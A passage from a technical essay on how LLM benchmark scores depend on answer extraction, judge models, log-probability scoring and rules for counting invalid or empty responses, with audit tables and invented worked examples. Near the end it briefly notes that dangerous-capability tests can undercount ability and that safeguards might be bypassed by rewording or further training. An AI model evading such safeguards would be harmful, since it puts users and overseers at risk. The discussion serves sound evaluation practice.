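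A low valid-response rate doesn't show how many correct answers were lost, either. More than 60% of Llama 3 70B's math responses were invalid, and this lowered its score by 29 points, so fewer than half of the invalid responses can have contained a correct answer. Losing correct answers also changed the ranking of the 36 models. Qwen3 32B dropped about 18 places on multiple-choice questions, and Llama 3 70B dropped about 13 on math.

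In the cybersecurity audit, Berriche and colleagues isolated the effect of the matching rule by applying three rules to the same stored responses. Exact match requires the whole response to equal the reference, prefix match requires only the beginning to match, and the third rule searches the response for an option letter. RedSage-Bench calculates all three scores without specifying which is official.

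| Model | Exact match | Prefix match | Letter search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 90.7% | 90.2% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 10.8% | 86.0% | 85.3% |
| Primus-Merged | 0.3% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 25.5% |

Primus-Merged usually gave the letter first and then continued in prose, so exact match rejected nearly all of its correct answers. The choice of matching rule hardly matters for GPT-5.4. Comparing the two models by exact match would therefore mostly measure how much they write after the letter.

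### Rescoring a math leaderboard

Mathematical answers are especially hard to match because the same value can be written in many forms. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the effect of replacing the scoring program for 1,324 difficult problems on its public ranking. The prompt had five demonstrations, and the old program required each response to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." Some models didn't copy this wording from the demonstrations, so the program rejected their answers.

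The old program had problems at three stages:

- It couldn't find 7/9 in a sentence that began "Therefore, the sum of the infinite geometric series is". It also extracted nothing from a response with 41 in a box.
- It couldn't convert some answers into mathematical objects. It rejected "100%" and reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to 0.
- It didn't recognise some equal values, such as 1/3 and 0.333333, or "k = 1" and 1.

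Hugging Face re-evaluated all 3,751 models with a new program, Math-Verify. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, with about 61 more problems marked correct per model. Qwen models' scores more than doubled. DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in a box that the old program couldn't read. In the overall ranking, which also includes other tests, the top four models stayed the same, but some others rose by 200 places or more.

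A more tolerant program can also accept answers that it should reject. For example, treating 0.333333 as 1/3 is reasonable for most problems but wrong for one that asks for an exact fraction. Hugging Face doesn't report how often the new program makes such mistakes, so the average gain may include a few wrongly accepted answers.

### Flexible patterns

Flexible patterns find more answers than strict ones but also produce more false matches. Berriche and colleagues publish a multiple-choice extractor that first looks for "Answer:" and a letter, then for a line with only a letter, then for a line that starts with one. If these rules all fail, it takes any standalone letter from A to D, ignoring case. As printed, the rule for the start of a line accepts a letter with or without a closing bracket after it, so it would read a line that begins with "Because" as B. The last rule would return A for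 the response about Mia.

Responses that repeat the options also cause false matches. On an audit question about which incident involved attackers taking control of emergency systems, Primus-Merged repeated the four options and then started a general explanation. The extractor took the first letter in the list, A, and marked the response wrong because the correct answer was B. If the correct answer had been A, the model would have got credit without choosing an option.

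The result also depends on which part of the response the extractor reads. In CTI-Bench, another audited benchmark, the model must give a code that describes how severe a software vulnerability is. Berriche and colleagues compared a rule that reads only the last line with one that takes the last code anywhere in the response. In cases where at least one rule found a code, the two gave different results 30.4% of the time overall and 96.5% of the time for Primus-Merged. In one response, Primus-Merged gave the correct code after "The final answer is:" and then continued with unrelated text about a course, so the last-line rule found no code, while the other rule found the correct one.

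Reading only the last line can also distort a comparison between prompts. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on listing the attack techniques in a report, using a prompt with no demonstrations, one with four, and a chain-of-thought prompt. The median gap between a model's best and worst prompts was 7 points, and the largest was 40. A model that reasons first may name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave some out of its last line. However, the models wrote new responses for each prompt, so their answers may also have changed. Rescoring the stored responses using their full text would show how much of the gap comes from the last-line rule.

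### A second model as reader or judge

A second language model can handle wording that doesn't match any extraction pattern. It can work as a reader, which extracts the answer for a program to compare with the reference, or as a judge, which is given the reference and determines whether the response is correct.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared automatic methods with human readers. They tested eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a corrected version of MMLU, and people read 1,000 of the responses. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The second model was xFinder, an 8-billion-parameter model trained to extract answers.

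| Method | No format given | Chain of thought | Format given | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Log-probabilities | 74.7 | not applicable | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |

With five demonstrations, the answers xFinder extracted matched human readings no more often than those extracted by the patterns, so a second model adds little when the responses are already uniform. A second model helps more when the evaluated model can write freely, but it still makes more mistakes than people do on chain-of-thought responses, where the human readers' agreement with one another was 97.0.

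xFinder's main mistake was to return a letter for responses that people had marked as having no valid answer. To study this, Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses whose reasoning supported one option but whose last line gave another. The 8-billion-parameter xFinder labelled only 1.9% of them as invalid. It did so for 10.9% of another 1,000 responses that argued for several options.

xFinder also sometimes solved the question itself. In one test on grade-school science questions, Molfese and colleagues gave it responses that didn't settle on any option. It returned a letter for 67.6% of them, and that letter was correct 82.3% of the time. A reader like this can give a weak model credit for the reader's own knowledge.

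Judges can make similar mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that about 60% to 65% of the errors made by its three best small judges were wrong answers marked as correct. Such judges tend to inflate scores, unlike strict patterns, which usually lower them.

Careful instructions can reduce the problem. In their standardised run, Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the judge and told it to copy out the response's answer before marking it, without correcting or inferring anything. One response from Llama 3.3 began with the correct category of software weakness, then contradicted itself and gave no final answer. The judge recorded no answer, whereas using a pattern to extract the first category would have made the response count as correct.

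GPT-5.4 was also one of the tested models, so it might have favoured its own answers. To check, Berriche and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the stored responses of nine models, including GPT-5.4, on almost all the tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.22 points higher when it marked its own responses than when Claude marked them.

Large judges take a lot of computation to run on every response, so Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model that classifies a response as correct or incorrect instead of generating text. It takes about 0.2 seconds per response on a laptop processor. They trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a label from the larger model. The table shows how often each method agreed with the larger model's labels.

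| Task | Strict pattern | Small classifier | Pattern, with classifier as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Passage questions | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Math | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

The fallback takes little compute because it uses the classifier only when the pattern finds no answer. But it can't help when the pattern finds an answer and the program then compares it incorrectly, so it recovers only a small part of the loss on multiple-choice and passage questions.

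The classifier performed about as well as judges up to 70 times its size. It had an advantage, though, because its training labels came from the same model as the test labels, so it could learn that model's tendencies. Small differences between the classifier and the best large judges therefore mean little. Its lead over strict patterns is much larger on most benchmarks. It also did nearly as well on responses from models left out of its training data.

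### Log-probabilities and written answers

In 2023, users of Hugging Face's leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to differences between three programs for running the test, all of which used five demonstrations.

| Program | What it scores | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
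|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | Probabilities of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% |
| Stanford's HELM | The letter that the model writes | 63.7% | 57.1% |
| lm-evaluation-harness, early 2023 | Probabilities of each letter with the full option text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

With the third method, LLaMA falls behind Falcon. The scoring method may not explain the whole gap, because the prompts also differed slightly. For example, only some of them named the subject of the test. The maintainers of lm-evaluation-harness later changed their program to match the original.

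The first two methods gave almost the same score for LLaMA, but they can disagree on individual questions. In Hugging Face's illustration, the correct letter has the highest probability of the four answer letters, but the most probable token overall is the word "Zygote". The original code marks the answer correct, while HELM marks it wrong. Demonstrations make such disagreements less likely because they show the model that a letter comes next.

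When instruction-tuned models are tested without demonstrations, the option letter most probable as the first token differs more often from the written answer, because the response may begin with "Sure" or an explanation. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six such models. On MMLU, they differed for 51.4% of Llama 2 7B's answers, and its accuracy was 41.0% from the text and 34.9% from the first token. The two methods can also give similar accuracies while differing on many individual questions. For Mixtral 8x7B, they differed on 9.0% of questions, but accuracy was 66.3% from the text and 65.9% from the first token.

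Reading only the first token can also hide refusals. Llama 2 7B refused all the moral scenarios questions in MMLU, but the log-probability method still picked an option for each one. On opinion questions, a format example ending in "Answer: C" made C the most probable first letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) also found that written answers changed less than first-token answers when the prompt changed. The exception was a Mistral model whose first-token and written answers usually matched.

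These are older models, but with newer ones too, either log-probabilities or written answers can give the higher score. On RedSage-Bench, log-probability scoring raised Gemma-4's score by 40.9 points and lowered Qwen3.6's by 26.7. But on MMLU's computer-security questions, Qwen3.6 scored higher with log-probabilities (80.0%) than with written answers (57.0%).

In Berriche and colleagues' standardised run, which used a different prompt setup and the GPT-5.4 judge, both models averaged about 87% on RedSage-Bench. This is close to Gemma-4's log-probability score and Qwen3.6's earlier score from written answers, so the lower of each model's two scores probably understated what it could do. An evaluator who finds a large gap between the methods should read some responses before choosing either score.

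### Validating an extractor

The only way to know an extractor's error rates is to compare its results with human judgments. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) describes a simple design in which a person checked 100 responses from each of three models on each of four benchmarks, 1,200 in total. The researchers then calculated how strongly pattern matching and a model judge each correlated with the human verdicts. However, a correlation doesn't show whether a method tends to miss correct answers or accept wrong ones.

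Overall accuracy has the same limitation. BLEURT, an older method for comparing texts, matched the labels in *BERT-as-a-Judge* 85.3% of the time on AIME 2025 but only 23.8% on ARC-Challenge. It was probably marking nearly every response as incorrect, which would give it high accuracy on a test that most models fail.

For a shot curve, the evaluator should validate the extractor as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of responses for every model and every k, because the form of the responses can change with both.
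2. Have people write down the answer that each response gives, or "no valid answer", without seeing the reference or the extractor's result. Molfese and colleagues also asked for a reason, such as a refusal, conflicting answers or a cut-off response.
3. Have two people label some of the same responses, to check that the instructions are clear.
4. Report the missed-answer rate, which is the share of responses with an answer for which the extractor returned nothing.
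5. Report the false-match rate, which is the share of the extractor's answers that differ from the human reading.
6. If the extractor needs changes, test the new version on a fresh sample.

Suppose people label 200 zero-shot and 200 five-shot responses from one model:

| | k = 0 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that give an answer | 190 | 198 |
| Missed answers | 19 (10.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |
| Answers that the extractor returned | 175 | 197 |
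| False matches | 7 (4.0%) | 2 (1.0%) |

To find the effect on accuracy, the evaluator also needs to know which of these errors changed the score. Let L be the share of all questions on which the extractor cost the model a correct answer, and G the share on which it gave undeserved credit. Then

A_extractor = A_human − L + G

and the change in accuracy between two values of k is

ΔA_extractor = ΔA_human − ΔL + ΔG

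If 12 of the 19 answers missed at k = 0 and one of the two missed at k = 5 were correct, the misses lowered the score by 6 points at k = 0 and 0.5 points at k = 5. If the false matches didn't change the score, the extractor would make the gain from the demonstrations look 5.5 points larger than it was.

Molfese and colleagues' results show a smaller effect of this kind. Going from no demonstrations to five raised average accuracy by 2.5 points when answers were extracted with patterns, but by only 1.0 point when they were extracted with xFinder. The share of responses in which the patterns found no answer fell from 5.5% to 0.8%.

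Small samples give only rough error rates. Five errors in 100 responses are consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 11%. Random samples can also miss rare problems. In the audit, people agreed with the GPT-5.4 judge on all 80 randomly chosen responses. They then checked 120 harder ones, where the judge had found no answer or its reading had differed from a pattern's, and found seven mistakes. Evaluators can use both kinds of sample, but only the random one can be used to estimate the overall error rate.

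### Whether following the format is part of the test

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider following a format an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for knowledge, mathematics or reading. Berriche and colleagues found that none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test format-following, so they told their judge to accept equivalent answers in any form. Strict formats can also make a model do worse. In Molfese and colleagues' tests, adding a format instruction lowered average accuracy on science and math questions from 46.1% to 43.6%, even when xFinder read the answers, and the models may have reasoned less before answering.

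Many people use language models inside software that needs answers in a fixed form. A program that accepts only a single letter cannot use a paragraph, even if the paragraph gives the correct answer. Marking that paragraph correct would hide the failure. Ignoring format also leaves more to the evaluator's judgement, because someone has to decide how much an answer can be repaired before it no longer counts as the model's own.

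Whether a correct answer in an unexpected form should count depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. It should count if the claim is about mathematical ability. If the claim is about how well a model works in a particular program, the evaluator should use that program's own rule. An evaluator can compute both scores from the same stored responses and publish them together. Primus-Merged's 80.0% under prefix match is the better estimate of its cybersecurity knowledge, and its 0.3% under exact match shows how rarely it gave a correct response that software accepting only the bare answer could use. A strict score is fair only if the prompt clearly states the required format, because otherwise the score also depends on whether the model happens to use a format the extractor accepts.

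## Deciding how invalid responses count

Some responses will still be invalid after the evaluator corrects the test's settings and checks the extractor. The evaluator must then either give those questions a score or leave them out, and this choice can affect a shot curve more than the demonstrations do.

Take an invented test of 1,000 questions with four options each. With no demonstrations, a model gives 300 invalid responses and 490 correct answers. With eight demonstrations, it gives 20 invalid responses and 735 correct answers. The evaluator could count the invalid responses in five ways:

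| Rule for invalid responses | Zero-shot | Eight-shot | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24.5 |
| Exclude | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |
| Credit at chance | 56.5% | 74.0% | 17.5 |
| Assign a default answer | 58.0% | 73.9% | 15.9 |
| Regenerate after a repair | 70.0% | 75.0% | 5.0 |

For the default answer, the evaluator records "A" for every invalid response, which happens to be correct for 90 of the 300 questions and 4 of the 20. For the last row, the evaluator fixes the fault and reruns the failed questions, which adds 210 and 15 correct answers, respectively.

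All five rules fit one formula:

score = (n_correct + q × n_invalid) / N

Here, q is the share of invalid responses that the evaluator treats as correct. Counting them all as wrong sets q to 0, and giving chance credit on a four-option test sets it to 0.25. If the evaluator substitutes a default answer, q is the share of those cases in which the default is right, which is 0.30 in the zero-shot run. The evaluator can also measure q by regenerating the invalid responses. If 210 out of 300 are then correct, q is 0.70.

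Exclusion also implies a value of q, although nothing in the calculation shows it. If c is the accuracy over valid responses, then setting q = c gives

(c × n_valid + c × n_invalid) / N = c

So excluding invalid responses is the same as assuming that the model would have been right as often on those questions as on the rest. In the invented test, regeneration confirms this assumption. If the second run had produced 120 more correct answers instead of 210, the zero-shot score would have been 61.0%, and exclusion would have overstated it by 9 points.

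### What each rule measures

When invalid responses count as wrong, the score measures how often the model, with a given prompt and extractor, gives a correct answer that a program can use. If a fault in the test caused the invalid responses, the score misleads readers who treat it as a measure of the model's ability.

Excluding invalid responses measures how reliable the readable answers are, which is useful to someone who can pass the unreadable ones to a person or another model. But if failures are more common on hard questions, exclusion makes the test easier. Suppose a model would get 90% of 600 easy questions right and 40% of 400 hard ones, for a score of 70.0%. A low token limit then cuts off half of its responses to the hard questions before they reach an answer. Excluding those 200 responses raises the score to 77.5%, although the model now answers fewer questions correctly. Counting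 them as wrong gives 62.0%.

A variant of exclusion is to compare two conditions only on questions with a valid response in both. Both scores then cover the same questions, which removes one source of bias, but the comparison still omits every question with an invalid response in either condition.

Chance credit estimates the score if someone had replaced each invalid response with a random guess. It makes a generative score more comparable with log-probability scoring, which always picks an option. It is closely related to a formula that some exams use to discourage guessing. With R right answers, W wrong answers, B blanks and m options, that formula is R − W/(m − 1). Since N = R + W + B,

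R + B/m = N/m + ((m − 1)/m) × (R − W/(m − 1))

The left side is the number of points with chance credit. For a fixed test, it is a constant plus a multiple of the exam formula, so the two methods rank models in the same order. Chance credit can mislead because a model that never answers gets 25% on a four-option test and 50% on a true-or-false test. It also makes little sense for open questions, where a random guess is almost never right.

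Scoring invalid responses as a default answer is appropriate when the deployed software does the same. For instance, a message filter might block any message when it can't read the model's verdict, so the evaluator should score those cases as "block". If the software has no such rule, the default is arbitrary and can produce a high score by itself. If 90% of the test messages are harmless and the default is "harmless", a model that returns nothing scores 90%.

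Regeneration measures what the model can do once the fault is gone. It can mislead if the repair makes the task easier or if some models get more attempts than others. The evaluator should therefore rerun responses only for being invalid, not for being wrong, and allow the same maximum number of attempts for every model and every k.

Rerunning only the failed questions also mixes two setups in one score. Rerunning the whole test avoids this but can change answers that were already valid. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, the standardised setup raised most models' scores on most benchmarks but lowered Primus-Merged's scores on the five RedSage-Bench tasks by 2.6 to 5.5 points. If the evaluator reruns everything, both the original and the new score belong in the report.

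### Bounds on the gain

An evaluator who can't justify any value of q can still work out how far the result could move. In the invented test, the zero-shot score lies between 49.0%, if all 300 missing answers would have been wrong, and 79.0%, if all would have been right. The eight-shot score lies between 73.5% and 75.5%. The smallest possible gain combines the lowest eight-shot score with the highest zero-shot score:

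73.5 − 79.0 = −5.5 points

The largest combines the opposite extremes:

75.5 − 49.0 = +26.5 points

In general, let A₀ and Aₖ be the accuracies over all questions, and u₀ and uₖ the shares of invalid responses. The gain that the evaluator would have found if every response had been readable lies between

Aₖ − A₀ − u₀ and Aₖ − A₀ + uₖ

The width of this range is the sum of the two invalid shares, u₀ + uₖ. Here it is 32 points, so the data alone can't rule out that the demonstrations made the model slightly worse.

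The extremes are unlikely, though. Even if all 20 missing eight-shot answers were wrong, the gain would disappear only if the model were right on at least 245 (81.7%) of the 300 questions with missing zero-shot answers. It was right on 70.0% of the questions with readable zero-shot answers, so the questions with missing answers would have to be easier for it.

A small second run can narrow the range. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of the 300 failed questions at random, reruns them after a repair, and finds 35 correct. The estimate of q is then 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.83, and the repaired zero-shot score is 70.0%, give or take 3.8 points. This interval covers only the uncertainty about the missing answers, so the usual error bars for the choice of questions and demonstrations still apply.

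The bounds are even wider for Gemma-4-E4B in *CAVEWOMAN*, running from −15.4 to +47.5 points. Shorter outputs raised the model's valid-response rate from 49.2% to 87.9%, and its accuracy over all questions rose from 36.5% to 71.9%. Dividing accuracy by the valid-response rate gives an accuracy on valid responses of about 74% before and 82% after. The gain is therefore about 35 points if invalid responses count as wrong, but about 8 points if they are excluded.

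### What the rules did to published scores

The most extreme case in the audit comes from a CTI-Bench task in which the model must match a described software vulnerability with its type of weakness. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers out of 1,000, both correct. It scores 100.0% under the benchmark's own rule, which excludes invalid responses, and 0.2% if they count as wrong. Two correct answers are very weak evidence of accuracy, since a model with a true accuracy of only 16% would get both right about one time in 40.

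In the audit's standardised run, Gemma-4 scored 70.9% on this task, far from both of the original scores. The audit includes similar figures for other models and tasks:

| Model and task | Excluded | Counted as wrong | Standardised run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron, software weaknesses | 100.0% | 9.4% | 94.1% |
| Foundation-Sec, true-or-false questions | 77.8% | 1.5% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.3, threat intelligence | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
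| Gemma-4, attack techniques | 58.3% | 0.7% | 92.3% |
| Primus-Merged, threat intelligence | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task for which excluding invalid responses and counting them as wrong give scores that differ by more than 5 points. In all 19, the score with invalid responses excluded is closer to the standardised score. It is within 7 points in 12 cases but off by more than 20 in the other seven. Exclusion therefore predicted the standardised score better, but not reliably. The standardised run is also an imperfect check, because it changed the prompts, generation settings and scoring for every question, including those that already had readable answers.

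The number of readable answers doesn't show whether excluding the unreadable ones will give a score close to the standardised one. Foundation-Sec gave only nine readable answers on the true-or-false task. Seven were correct, and the resulting score of 77.8% happens to be close to its standardised score. On the threat-intelligence task, about 85% of its responses were readable, but excluding the rest gave a score 23.5 points below the standardised one.

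Some tests measure the size of an error, so counting a response as "wrong" needs a definition. On AthenaBench, the model rates the severity of vulnerabilities, and the program calculates the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from the reference ratings. The score is

100 × max(0, 1 − MAD / 7.7)

The released code leaves out any rating it can't parse. When Berriche and colleagues gave those responses the maximum deviation instead, the scores of nine of the ten models changed. The median drop was 55.9 points and the largest was 85.4. Gemma-4's released score was also 85.4, so it probably fell to about zero. The model scored 87.8 in the standardised run, so the low score would have badly understated its ability. CTI-Bench reports the MAD itself, where lower is better, so an evaluator who entered 0 for a missing response would record a perfect prediction.

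Mixing rules for counting invalid responses can distort an average or a comparison between tasks. Gemma-4 scores 100.0% on the CTI-Bench task and 9.5% on SecEval, but only the SecEval score counts every question. When both scores count every question, CTI-Bench falls to 0.2%, below SecEval. The standardised scores are 70.9% on CTI-Bench and 78.3% on SecEval. Readers often can't detect such a mixture, because only one of the eight benchmarks in the audit came with a documented rule for the denominator.

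Excluding invalid responses does little harm when nearly every response is valid. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same prompts to seven systems through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs) and through chat websites. They excluded empty responses, refusals and anything else without a readable answer. This removed only 71 of 102,048 responses, too few to change overall accuracy by even a tenth of a percentage point.

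The effect can still matter when two scores are close. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.9% on the website and 91.5% through the API, with valid-response rates of 98.0% and 99.3%. Multiplying each accuracy by its valid-response rate gives about 92.0% and 90.9%, which roughly halves the website's lead. Evaluations therefore need to report the valid-response rate for each result, even when the average rate is high.

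Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, also describe excluding unreadable responses. They tested 53 models on simple arithmetic, and their extractor failed on 1.3% of the 500 responses they checked by hand. The failures included contradictory answers, answers buried in thousands of tokens, and endless repetition. Srivastava and colleagues call these "genuine model issues" and give that as a reason to exclude them. That seems a better reason to count them as wrong, especially in a study of whether models write too much, because excluding them removes some of the worst examples of overlong output.

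Their published pseudocode appears to contradict the text. It adds every question to the total, whether or not the answer was right, so an unreadable response lowers the accuracy. With a failure rate of 1.3%, the two methods give similar results. The difference could be much larger in their experiment with a limit of 1,024 tokens, where accuracy fell from 72% to 44%. If many responses stopped before reaching an answer, excluding them would hide part of that fall.

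An evaluator can also make no claim when too many responses are invalid. *CAVEWOMAN* requires a starting valid-response rate of at least 95%. The invented test starts at 70%, so under this rule an evaluator would report no gain. The rule prevents some serious mistakes. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to gain 5 points from shortened questions, but the extractor had found an answer in only 3.7% of the model's responses to the full questions.

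This caution discards information about 45 of the study's 80 combinations of model, dataset and type of compression, because their starting rates were below 95%. The threshold also allows small false gains. If accuracy over valid responses stays at 80% while the valid-response rate rises from 95% to 100%, accuracy over all questions rises by 4 points. Reporting the bounds would keep the information and show how little can be concluded from it.

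An evaluator can also exclude an entire model. *CAVEWOMAN* left Kimi-K2.6 out of its averages because, when told to write briefly, the model used up the token limit on reasoning and returned no visible text for 99% to 100% of the questions. A version of DeepSeek-R1 also ran out of tokens at the strictest setting, but it stayed in the study with scores near zero. The different treatment is partly justified, since Kimi failed at every level of shortening and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely only at the strictest. But an average over the remaining models doesn't show how often such a limit makes a model unusable.

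### How to count an immediate end-of-sequence token

A response that contains only an EOS token doesn't show what the model would have answered. How to count it depends on what caused it.

| Origin | What to do first | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Service fault | Send the identical request again | If it keeps failing, leave it out of both totals and report the number |
| Prompt that makes EOS likely | Repair the prompt and rerun the test | Wrong in the original score, with the repaired score beside it |
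| Refusal | Keep it and don't retry | Depends on the claim |
| None of these | Keep it | Wrong, unless the instructions allow a blank |

A service failure provides no evidence about the model. Berriche and colleagues apply this principle to the model that judges the answers. They count an empty response from the tested model as wrong, but if the judge's service fails, they exclude the question from both the numerator and the denominator. It makes sense to do the same when the tested model's service fails. Excluding many questions can still bias the result if the service fails more often on long prompts, and this bias is likely to matter more as k grows.

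When Wang and colleagues collected responses from chat websites, they retried after faults but kept refusals. If a response was still incomplete after 600 seconds, their program sent the prompt again in a new conversation. This is reasonable, but some of those responses might have been incomplete because they were very long, not because the service had failed. Retrying would then give the model a second chance.

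CyberMetric shows why empty responses caused by the prompt need two scores. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0% because it gave 490 empty responses, compared with 85.2% in the standardised run. Excluding the empty responses would raise its score to at least 50%, based on five correct answers out of at most ten. The 1.0% accurately describes the model's performance with the original prompt, but it is useless as an estimate of the model's cybersecurity knowledge.

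How a refusal counts depends on what the test measures. If the test measures how useful the model is, refusing a harmless question is a failure. If it measures knowledge, a refusal counts as a missing answer, since the model might have known it. In a test of safeguards, where the evaluator asks for dangerous help, a refusal is the desired result. An empty response alone doesn't establish that the model refused, so the evaluator needs the reason the response ended or an explicit refusal in the text.

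If the request succeeded, the template was correct and no filter intervened, the empty response reflects the model's behavior with that prompt. It should count as wrong in a test that requires an answer. If the test instead tells the model to leave a question blank when it is unsure, the evaluator needs a score that gives blanks and wrong answers different values, such as the exam formula.

The rule also has to cover repeated runs. Suppose the evaluator runs a question five times, and the model returns nothing three times and the correct answer twice. The average score is 0.4 if empty responses count as wrong and 1 if the evaluator excludes them. With a majority vote, the model gets the question wrong if empty responses count as votes and right if they don't. Excluding empty responses before the vote is a form of regeneration, because the model gets several chances to produce an answer.

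In a no-CoT test, a model that usually reasons first may return an empty response because it can't give the answer immediately, or because the required format is unfamiliar. Counting both cases as wrong fairly measures how the model behaves under the restriction, but not how much it could work out without written reasoning. To measure that, the evaluator can rerun the prompts that got empty responses with EOS banned at the first position and report the result separately.

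### Measuring the system or the ability

The case for counting invalid responses as wrong is that users need a model to give usable answers, not just to know them. A customer who receives an empty message gets no benefit from the model's knowledge, and a company choosing between two models needs to know how often each will fail. Excluding invalid responses from the score would also let a developer raise it by making the model answer less often.

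This argument works only if the test resembles the system that people use. A benchmark's stop sequence or extractor may exist nowhere else, so the failures it causes are weak evidence about real use. Even a test with almost no invalid responses may not reflect the product's accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was 3.4 points higher on average through the APIs than on the chat websites. A claim about a product should therefore be based on a test of that product that marks as wrong any failure its users would see.

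The case for measuring ability is that formatting problems are often easy to fix. Gemma-4's score on a test of types of software weakness rose from 0.2% to 70.9% with a different setup. The lower score would suggest that the model knows almost nothing about the subject, which would badly mislead someone planning to build a product with it or study how ability grows with model size. For these purposes, regenerating responses after a repair is the best of the five rules, because it replaces an assumption about the missing answers with a measurement.

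The difference matters more in tests of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer will add protections to a model if it scores at least 60% on a test of knowledge that could help someone carry out an attack. The zero-shot run in the invented test gives 49.0% with invalid responses counted as wrong, so the model seems to be below the threshold. But its true score could be as high as 79.0%, and regeneration puts it at 70.0%. An attacker could also fix the invalid responses, by rewording the prompt or adding a few examples, and wouldn't be hindered by the original test's failure to parse them.

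An undercount is usually the worse mistake in such a test, because it can lead to the release of a dangerous model without protections, whereas an overcount leads to unnecessary precautions. Those precautions also have drawbacks, so the score that treats every missing answer as correct should be used as an upper bound rather than an estimate. If even that bound is below the threshold, the invalid responses can't change the decision. If the threshold lies between the lower and upper bounds, the evaluator should repair the test and run it again before concluding that the model is safe.

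If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses every dangerous question scores zero. This score shows that its safeguards worked on those prompts, but not whether it could answer the questions without them. Someone might get around the safeguards with another prompt or remove them by training the model further. Evaluators should therefore measure ability with a version of the model that doesn't refuse, if one is available, and test the safeguards separately.

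A developer can benefit from excluding invalid responses, which usually makes a model look better in an advertisement, or from counting them as wrong, which makes it look safer in a test of dangerous abilities. The evaluator should therefore choose the main rule before seeing any scores and use it for every model and every k.

### What a report must state

Berriche and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers publish the denominator rule and the rate of invalid responses, along with the exact prompt, generation settings and extractor. They also recommend storing the raw outputs, so that others can apply a different counting rule without running the model again. For a shot curve, the report should give the following for every model and every k:

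1. The number of questions asked, valid responses and correct answers. A reader can calculate the first three scores in the invented test, and the bounds, from these numbers and the number of options.
2. The number of invalid responses of each kind, with immediate EOS, truncation, refusals and unreadable text listed separately.
3. The number of requests that failed because of the service, and whether they remain in the total.
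4. The main counting rule and the reason for choosing it. If the evaluator averages several tasks, the rule has to be the same for all of them, or the report must say where it differs.
5. Accuracy over all questions and over valid responses, with bounds on any gain if the two accuracies lead to different conclusions.
6. For any repair, what the evaluator changed, which questions ran again, how many attempts each one got and how many answers were right. The original score must stay in the report.
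7. The exact version of the model and the date of the run, since a company can change a model behind the same name.

For the invented test, most of this fits in a small table:

| | k = 0 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Empty, EOS first | 220 | 5 |
| Cut short | 50 | 10 |
| Unreadable text | 30 | 5 |
| Valid responses | 700 | 980 |
| Correct answers | 490 | 735 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 49.0% | 73.5% |
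| Accuracy over valid responses | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Accuracy after the repair | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Lowest and highest possible accuracy | 49.0% to 79.0% | 73.5% to 75.5% |

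## Testing whether demonstrations improve the task or only the answer format

In the invented test of 1,000 questions, eight demonstrations raised accuracy over all questions by 24.5 points and the valid-response rate from 70% to 98%. Because A = v × c, an evaluator can split the gain exactly:

ΔA = c̄Δv + v̄Δc

Here Δ is the change from the zero-shot to the eight-shot run, and a bar marks the average of the two runs. Accuracy over valid responses rose from 70% to 75%, so c̄ is 0.725. The average valid-response rate, v̄, is 0.84:

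0.725 × 0.28 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 0.203 + 0.042 = 0.245

By this count, 20.3 points come from more valid responses and 4.2 from higher accuracy among valid responses. Without the averages, the split would depend on which change the evaluator applied first. More valid responses would account for 19.6 points if calculated with the zero-shot accuracy and 21.0 with the eight-shot accuracy.

### Following each question across both runs

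The formula has a flaw, because c covers 700 questions in one run and 980 in the other, and the added questions may be easier. Only a comparison question by question can reveal this. Here are two made-up sets of results that both fit the totals:

| Questions | Number | Right zero-shot | Right eight-shot, case A | Right eight-shot, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid in both runs | 690 | 483 | 525 | 483 |
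| Valid only zero-shot | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| Valid only eight-shot | 290 | – | 210 | 252 |
| Valid in neither | 10 | – | – | – |
| Total | 1,000 | 490 | 735 | 735 |

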